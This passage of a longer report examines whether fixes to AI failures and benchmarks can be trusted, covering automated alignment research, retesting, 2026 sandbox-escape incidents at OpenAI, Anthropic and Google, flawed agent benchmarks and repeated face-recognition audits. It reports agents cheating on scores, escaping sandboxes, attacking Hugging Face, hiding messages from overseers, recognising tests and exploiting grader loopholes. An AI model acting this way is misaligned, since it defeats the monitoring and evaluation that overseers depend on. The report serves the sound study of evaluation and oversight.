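For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

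The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the results. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look even larger by reporting that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

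The agents' main advantage was that they could try many things cheaply. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Starting the agents off with a human idea made no difference to their results. If developers leave faults alone mainly because skilled staff have no time for them, agents like these could make a large difference.

The improvements mostly held outside the tests the agents had worked on. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated tool that tests for misbehavior in staged conversations. However, when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

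Anthropic also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In this experiment, however, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

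Nobody has shown that the repairs would last, either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to improve models at coding and other work. The agents also had to be monitored for cheating. A monitoring model found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly in the form of resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

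Anthropic's Alignment Science blog titled the report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Researchers had already spent years building public tests for deception and sycophancy, but a new finding often comes with only a single test or a few transcripts from users. Since working on one test did not produce a general improvement, the developer would first have to build several more that provoke the same fault in different ways.

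Confirming that a repair worked is particularly hard for rare faults. Suppose an agent wipes a personal folder once in every 10,000 sessions. With millions of users this would be a serious problem, but a test of 10,000 sessions would show no deletions about 37% of the time, even if the developer had changed nothing. An automated researcher that trains a model for half an hour and then checks its score would have almost no evidence of whether the repair had worked.

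## How can anyone tell that a repair has worked?

A common fault is easier to retest than a rare one, because testers soon see any change in how often it occurs. But a better score after a repair may only mean that the model has learned to pass the test.

### What should a retest include?

Suppose a university group publishes 100 tasks in which a coding agent might delete files that the user told it to keep. The agent passes 50 of them. Its developer retrains it, reruns the tasks and announces that it now passes 95. The group then writes 100 new tasks that test for the same failure in other ways, for example with shortcuts from another operating system instead of Windows junctions. The old agent passes 50 of these and the retrained one passes 60. The retraining closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on the published tasks but only 20% on the new ones, by the measure that Chen and colleagues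 used for Anthropic's automated researchers. These numbers are invented, but a developer that reran only the published tasks would miss such a difference.

The retest should still include the published tasks. If the agent fails them, the developer hasn't fixed even the reported problem, and nobody needs to write fresh tasks yet. A few fresh tasks can reveal a bad repair. If the agent passes 12 out of 20, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, but it is almost certainly not 95%. With 120 passes out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. Once a developer has seen the fresh tasks, it can train on them, so testers have to keep some back for the next version.

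A retest should also look for regressions in ordinary work. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 jobs contain the trap, and the repair reduces deletions from 50 to 40. If the repair also makes the agent avoid deletion so often that it fails an extra 2% of the other 9,900 jobs, it has prevented 10 deletions and spoiled 198 jobs. That might be worthwhile if the files were irreplaceable, but a retest that counted only deletions would miss the spoiled jobs.

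Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, complains that red teams often find a weakness once and never repeat the test on later versions. He proposes that experts turn these findings into tests that software can rerun on every release. He works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software does this, but the advice is still sound. In his tests, some agents also claimed to have recorded something when they had never used the tool for it. A retest should therefore check the log of what the agent did, since the agent's own summary may be wrong.

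OpenAI says that when it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, it retested the model against all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and began a new round with its latest automated attackers.

The retest is more convincing if someone other than the repairer does it. An engineer who has just fixed the junction problem tends to think of variations the fix already covers, and has little reason to keep looking after a good result. But outsiders often can't retest a company's internal safeguards unless the company invites them back. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The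 Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

### How can a model pass without a repair?

Training can stop a behaviour on the test without stopping it elsewhere. Suppose every practice task hides the trap in a folder called "old tests". Until someone changes the name, the model earns the same reward whether it learns to check where folders lead or just to be careful with folders of that name. Chen and colleagues' agents had this problem when they worked on only one test.

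Developers can reduce the risk by training a general skill that many failures have in common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from this and similar failures. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. OpenAI reports that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it published no figures.

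Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the real situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The model didn't always repeat its old behaviour, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not recreate every situation exactly. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI classed those they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions, which an outside tester might have classed differently, was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage only because it timed out.

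A model can also behave well because it recognises the test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning showed such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. We can't infer from a single experiment how often released models recognise tests, but a rise like this could distort a retest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. As recognition rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

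Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. But more recent cases show that a model's beliefs about a test can strongly affect what it does. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. They had read about the evaluation online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so many kept attacking for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

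Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a September case in which another OpenAI agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post. The agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of finding information online, and searched a stored copy of the test for the answer.

Mistaking real systems for a test can be more dangerous than the reverse. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares this year's incidents using the companies' statements and news reports. In Anthropic's case, an evaluation told models that they were in an offline simulation when they were connected to the internet. Some broke into real systems, thinking they were part of the exercise, while one stopped after recognising that its target was real. A model that thinks it is in a test may therefore behave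 better or worse than usual, depending on what it thinks the test allows. Testers can make their tasks harder to tell apart from real work, but they also need to monitor the model after release.

### Results before and after mitigation

Many retests measure a model together with its filters, instructions and monitors. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should publish results both with and without these protections, because either figure alone can mislead. It found that leading companies rarely evaluated both versions, that their methods were not standardised, and that they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

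Suppose a model takes a harmful action in half of a set of tests, and a filter blocks 99% of those actions. The developer can then improve the filter or retrain the model.

| Version | Harmful actions without the filter | Harmful actions with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model and filter | 50% | 0.5% |
| Original model, filter that blocks 99.9% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Retrained model, original filter | 5% | 0.05% |

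If the developer publishes only the results with the filter, the two new versions look equally good, even though one is ten times as likely as the other to do harm when someone gets around the filter. Publishing only the results without the filter would hide the benefit of the better filter, which made the product ten times safer for most customers.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the protections that customers' versions have, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A result with those protections would have been accurate for customers but would not have helped predict what happened in July. Results without them are also needed, because companies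 run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, often with fewer protections.

Developers may object that these figures would show criminals how much they could gain by defeating a safeguard. To address this, the paper proposes requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and setting minimum standards for what companies tell the public. That would protect sensitive details, but customers and independent researchers would still have to rely on officials to notice when a company had improved only its filter.

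### Did OpenAI's repairs last?

The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are an unusually good test of whether repairs last, because the company published dated accounts of both the failures and its responses. The table draws mainly on the company's August post and the longer technical report released with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Left one another messages on a shared server during training, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
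| Late June | Gained administrator access to the server | Staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Blocked the known routes, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back online by a new route, set up another message board and broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet discovered the activity |
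| 19–25 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Detected the activity, disabled the evaluation and stopped all work with the main model involved |
| August | | Tightened isolation and monitoring, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August |
| 20 September | Got around internet restrictions in a training run and questioned a public chatbot | Stopped the run by hand and later paused other work with its most capable models |
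| 1 October | | Resumed training after further repairs |

The repair in early July would probably have passed a retest of the original cases, since OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about. But agents looking for a new route got past it in about a day. Rebuilding the server had also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI had trained these agents while the earlier board and internet access were available, and unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to the main model. Repairing the server couldn't remove what the model had learned, so the agents soon made another board.

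OpenAI had already learned some of these lessons from its long-horizon model. By 20 July, when it published its account of pausing that model, it had been using the new monitoring for several weeks. But its monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It based that estimate on a test using the same incident, which it had already studied to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If those improvements went into the deployed system, the estimate overstates how well that system would detect the next incident.

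The August measures, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), went much further. The company required stronger isolation for risky work and monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

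OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test with bait, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of these tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced this fault, since it tested the model without those safeguards. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of unauthorised behaviour, such as the attacks on software suppliers that Astra carried out in UK AISI's simulations. OpenAI also conceded in its launch material that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

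The escape on 20 September began when the agent's ordinary searches failed. It looked for a way around the restrictions and found a gap in the network's filtering. After a successful trial, it sent 18 more questions to an outside chatbot. The gap was different from those in July, but the behaviour was similar, in that an agent that could not finish its task went outside the limits to get help. OpenAI wrote that its training "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but still decided not to resume training that model. A penalty in training therefore does not prove that a behaviour has gone. At most, it should make the behaviour rarer as training continues.

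Detection was much faster the second time. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. In September, the alert came within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the run did not shut down automatically as planned, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, they missed their 30-minute limit by about two hours. The harm was also far smaller than in July, but the task and the model were different, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new safeguards.

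OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September escape. It then looked for new cases, which it had not done thoroughly enough in early July. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving frontier training into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. These models found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

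That claim is carefully limited and more believable than a promise that no agent will get out again. The exercise was a much better retest than July's because the attackers were free to try new routes. But OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided when the result was good enough. Its models might also share blind spots with the models they were supposed to contain.

### Did other companies learn from one another?

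The cases at Anthropic and Google mostly had a different cause. An outside evaluation environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out. Google's Gemini also had unintended internet access when it reached three real organisations in May, during an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI security. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but only after it had got in. In at least one case at each company, an invented target had the same name as a real organisation.

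Meta's case is harder to classify. Axios reported in August that Meta had seen models escape from their sandboxes during internal testing, which sounds closer to OpenAI's experience than to a misconfigured outside evaluation. According to the same report, UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't use those counts to rank the companies without knowing how many tests each model took, but they suggest that the tendency to exceed a task is not confined to one developer's training.

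Anthropic responded by pausing external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It began checking each environment before a test and added classifiers that can block suspicious actions and end a task. It also searched its records for similar incidents. A review of 141,006 evaluation sessions had led it to disclose three on 30 July. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had missed because the original review left out some sessions. A clean result from a search for past failures, like one from a retest, covers only the cases somebody checked.

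Anthropic's failure to notice the incident may also have affected other companies. If Anthropic had noticed it in January and warned the industry, Irregular and Google would have had a specific reason to check the connection before their evaluation in May. Google reportedly said nothing publicly at first because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage. That is a poor test of whether other developers need to know, because they could have had the same open connection with a model that didn't stop.

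By September, OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, much as the earlier evaluations had assumed that their environments were offline. OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to spend weeks in August strengthening and attacking its network controls, but it left open a route that an agent found during one search task. Neither OpenAI's own July break-in nor Anthropic's warning had led it to check that route beforehand.

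## What happens when the fault is in the evaluation itself?

A retest can confirm a repair only if the test works. When a grader marks correct programs as wrong, the developer receives a finding about a fault its model doesn't have. A grader that passes bad work hides a real fault, so nobody tries to repair it.

Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which let people compare models tested months apart. Benchmarks have faults, such as errors in the answer key, broken graders and tasks that an agent can pass without doing them. The group that maintains a benchmark can publish a corrected version, and so can anyone else if the tasks are public. If the tasks are secret, hardly anyone outside the group can see the errors.

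Correcting a benchmark takes many hours of expert work and breaks the comparison with older scores. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of 100 mathematics problems, and a model solves 60% of those problems and 60% of the rest. It scores 42, because its 18 correct answers to the faulty problems are marked wrong. After the correction it scores 60, so a chart that joins the two scores shows rapid progress even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, the maintainers have to retest the old models, which costs money and is impossible if a developer has withdrawn them.

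### Ten benchmarks for agents

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents against two requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it has done the task. Seven benchmarks failed the first requirement and seven failed the second. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

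| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks in which it should refuse a request | 38% of airline tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming jobs | An agent can overwrite the tests with one that always passes | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
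| WebArena | Using websites | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on those 46 tasks |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returns an empty reply passed 38%, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the simulated customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes those tasks.

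The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer measure how much an agent could gain from a loophole, not how far published scores were wrong. Developers don't enter agents that do nothing, for example. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better estimates of the error in published scores, because Zhu and colleagues got them from AI-written code and a leading agent's actual results.

Zhu and colleagues turned their experience into a checklist and tried it on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills that was still in development. One of its graders checked the database's log for SLEEP, a command that attackers use to make a database pause. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran the command, and this inflated scores by 32.5%. They repaired that check and closed another shortcut, which cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points. The checklist evidently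 finds serious faults, but here the people who found them could also fix them, while for the other benchmarks somebody else had to accept the findings and make the changes.

Maintainers have since corrected at least two of them. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a repaired version in July 2025, the same month as the checklist, so the paper probably didn't prompt it. The lab had spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release and hundreds more on maintenance, and still collected about 300 reports of problems. It thanked 11 students for the fixes. A benchmark that depends on live websites needs continual maintenance. Even after the repairs, a notice on the *OSWorld* site warned that eight tasks involving Google Drive might fail to start because of network changes.

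The τ-bench maintainers took longer, releasing corrected tasks in March 2026 and marking the original version as outdated, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ-bench*. Correcting the answer key may not stop an agent that does nothing from passing, because when the agent should refuse a request, the correct result is an unchanged database.

The old tasks also remain in circulation. A Princeton University leaderboard has kept a *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, with a warning that 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults. Princeton also offers the other 26 as a clean set. According to the *Benchmark* page for that set, some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the rules. Dropping bad tasks is the easiest repair, but it makes scores less precise. For a model that passes half the tasks, the margin of error grows from about 14 points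 with 50 tasks to about 19 with 26.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up on

SWE-bench Verified was made to fix faults in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that gave models real bug reports from open-source software and graded their fixes with tests written by the projects' programmers. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed. AI developers soon quoted scores on this set at most major model launches.

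Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the same kinds of fault remained. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a model could write a correct fix and still fail.

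OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and since the best models had already reached 80.9%, most of the remaining improvement would have to come from guessing what the faulty tests required.

Some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI could have rewritten the faulty tests,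 but it couldn't remove the memorized answers from other companies' models, so it stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same.

Some tests were also too lenient, and people had known about this fault for longer. By July 2025, when Zhu and colleagues published their checklist, other researchers had shown that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes, and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong. OpenAI's audit was badly suited to finding such tests because it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

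OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also switched its public dashboard from the old benchmark to SWE-bench Pro, promising "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities" in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its support. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

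In this audit, software first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's coding agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the software had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

The best model had scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if it had passed every sound task, between 56 and 105 of its passes must have come from broken ones, depending on which count of broken tasks is right. Lenient tests can explain many of these passes, because the engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks didn't check part of what was requested. Models may also have seen some answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a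 company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so a finding that tests reject correct work is convenient for it when scores are rising more slowly, as they were on SWE-bench Verified. But it also published evidence that its own model had learned the answers, and it retracted its own advice, which makes its audits more believable. The audits were useful even though they repaired nothing. Developers who followed both recommendations switched benchmarks, then lost the replacement within five months. OpenAI named no successor and said only that it hoped others would build benchmarks written from scratch by experienced programmers.

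### Two corrections

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar share of faulty tasks but remained in use. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags, and released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

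Epoch therefore took a month to go from a public warning to a repair, but the errors had been there much longer. systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the first 300 problems to February 2025, more than 15 months before the correction. In that time, researchers and journalists used scores that were too low as evidence of how good AI had become at mathematics. Epoch reported, in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, as one would expect if a wrong answer key penalises every good model alike. The old scores were still a reasonable guide to which model was best, but they misled readers who wanted to know how close AI was to solving such problems.

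METR's mistake was in its arithmetic. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It estimates the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *h* is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of *h* and β that best fit a model's results. As METR (2026) explained in a note on 20 March, its software had also been penalising high values of β, which made every curve a little too flat.

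A small change in β can change the horizon a lot. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and β is 1, its horizon is four hours. If β is 0.8, which makes the curve flatter, the same pass rate gives about 5.7 hours. The error affected recent models most because METR has few tasks long enough to show where they start to fail. The correction on 3 March cut their horizons by up to 20%. METR has not named the person who found the mistake, which had apparently been there since the first estimates a year earlier.

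This repair took unusually little work because METR had kept the results of every run and could recalculate old scores without testing any model again. Changing the tasks in January had taken far more work. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. It also added 73 new tasks, then retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 fell by 57%, both much larger changes than the correction in March.

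METR also left some known weaknesses in place. When it excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving these alone is easier to defend than leaving the penalty would have been, because the penalty was a mistake, whereas experts can disagree about which curve is best. If METR changed its method whenever someone preferred another curve, the trend would be hard to follow. It published the alternatives, so readers can judge how much to trust the main figure.

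### Why were some benchmarks repaired?

| Benchmark | Who made the fault public | Time in use before action | Outcome | Old scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had selected the tasks | 18 months | OpenAI abandoned it | OpenAI stopped reporting them |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, an outside user | Under 5 months as OpenAI's recommendation | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | OpenAI advised caution |
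| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, its owner | Over 15 months for most problems | New version | Version 1 is still available, and Epoch rescored selected models |
| Time horizons | METR, their owner | About a year | Corrected calculation | METR replaced them on its tracker |

Epoch and METR each had paid staff whose reputation depended on the measurement. Epoch also had funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath, though this creates a problem because OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Academic groups are in a weaker position to maintain benchmarks because universities reward creating new ones much more than maintaining old ones. OSWorld shows that an academic group can still maintain a benchmark if it finds enough willing students.

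Cost isn't the only reason faulty evaluations go unrepaired, though. OpenAI could easily have afforded to repair SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks and answers were public and models had learned some of them, so correcting the faults would not have made it a reliable test. Corrected FrontierMath questions could still be useful because only 12 of its problems are public.

Version numbers and a public log make it easier to admit a fault. Epoch could correct 135 problems without hiding the old scores, because everyone could see which version each score belonged to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the March correction in a dated log, shows results from both the old and new task suites, and links to the data and code. But a log doesn't reach people who copied a number earlier. The January announcement gave Claude Opus 4.5 an uncorrected horizon of 320 minutes,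 and anyone who quotes that page repeats the mistake.

Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination but also stops outsiders from checking them. OSWorld's users could report hundreds of problems because they could open the tasks and see what had gone wrong, but a mathematician who doubted a FrontierMath answer usually couldn't see it. Maintainers of secret benchmarks therefore have to pay for checks that users of public ones do for free. The audits by Epoch and OpenAI show that AI has made those checks cheaper, and a maintainer could now run one before publishing any scores.

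## When have audits changed behaviour?

A sound evaluation leads to changes only if someone acts on it. To find out whether anyone did, somebody has to repeat the test after the results are published. Few AI audits have been repeated. The best-known repeated audit tested software that guesses from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman.

### Three companies named, two not

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold to other software makers. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because earlier sets contained few women with darker skin (4.4% of the faces in one of them). The three products classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, but women with darker skin, who made up 21.3% of the faces, accounted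 for at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the paper on 19 December 2017, before naming them in public. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

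| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 8.7 |
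| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 6.6 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper, and the largest improvements were for the group the audit had found worst served. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Microsoft's change was a full repair. According to VentureBeat, the company revised and expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, genders and ages.

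This is good evidence that the audit had an effect, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, Amazon would have improved by about 19 points, roughly as much as Microsoft did, even though the first study hadn't named it. Raji and Buolamwini also picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the two weren't a random comparison group. With only five companies, one unusual product could change the result.

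A private warning from people who were clearly going to publish may have mattered as much as the bad press that followed. IBM released its new version on 23 February, 66 days after receiving the paper but only two weeks after the New York Times article, so its engineers had probably started before the article appeared. Microsoft's update came after 189 days and Face++'s one day later. Naming several competitors at once may also have helped, since none of them would want to be the last with a bad score.

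IBM retested its software on a copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, far below the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Excluding the less confident answers removes many of the cases that the audit was about.

### Did the improvement spread?

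*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) retested Microsoft and Amazon in October 2019, this time with photographs of 80 celebrities. It also covered Clarifai, which no earlier audit had tested, and several tasks besides guessing gender. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product served best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
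| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

The two companies that auditors had already named had almost no accuracy gap left in classifying gender, while Clarifai's gap was about as wide as Microsoft's had been in 2017. But the same two companies were much less accurate at classifying age for darker-skinned women than for the group they served best. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

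The results fit that explanation, but nobody had measured the age gaps before the first audit, so they may have shrunk too. Age is also harder to guess than gender, and with only 20 celebrities in each group, a few people who look young for their age could shift the result. Clarifai's small gaps on age and smiles don't show that it worked well. It detected smiles correctly only 56% of the time, and a product that does badly for everyone has little room for a gap between groups.

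Amazon's improvement is hard to credit to *Actionable Auditing*. The company said it had made a "significant update" to its software in November 2018, after the August test but about two months before the paper came out. If that update closed the gap, Amazon made the repair before the paper publicly named the company. The American Civil Liberties Union had published a test of Amazon's software that summer, so the company was already under pressure, and it may have been planning the update anyway.

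Other face-analysis tasks still had large gaps after the updates. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A false match is more likely than a wrong guess about gender to get someone arrested.

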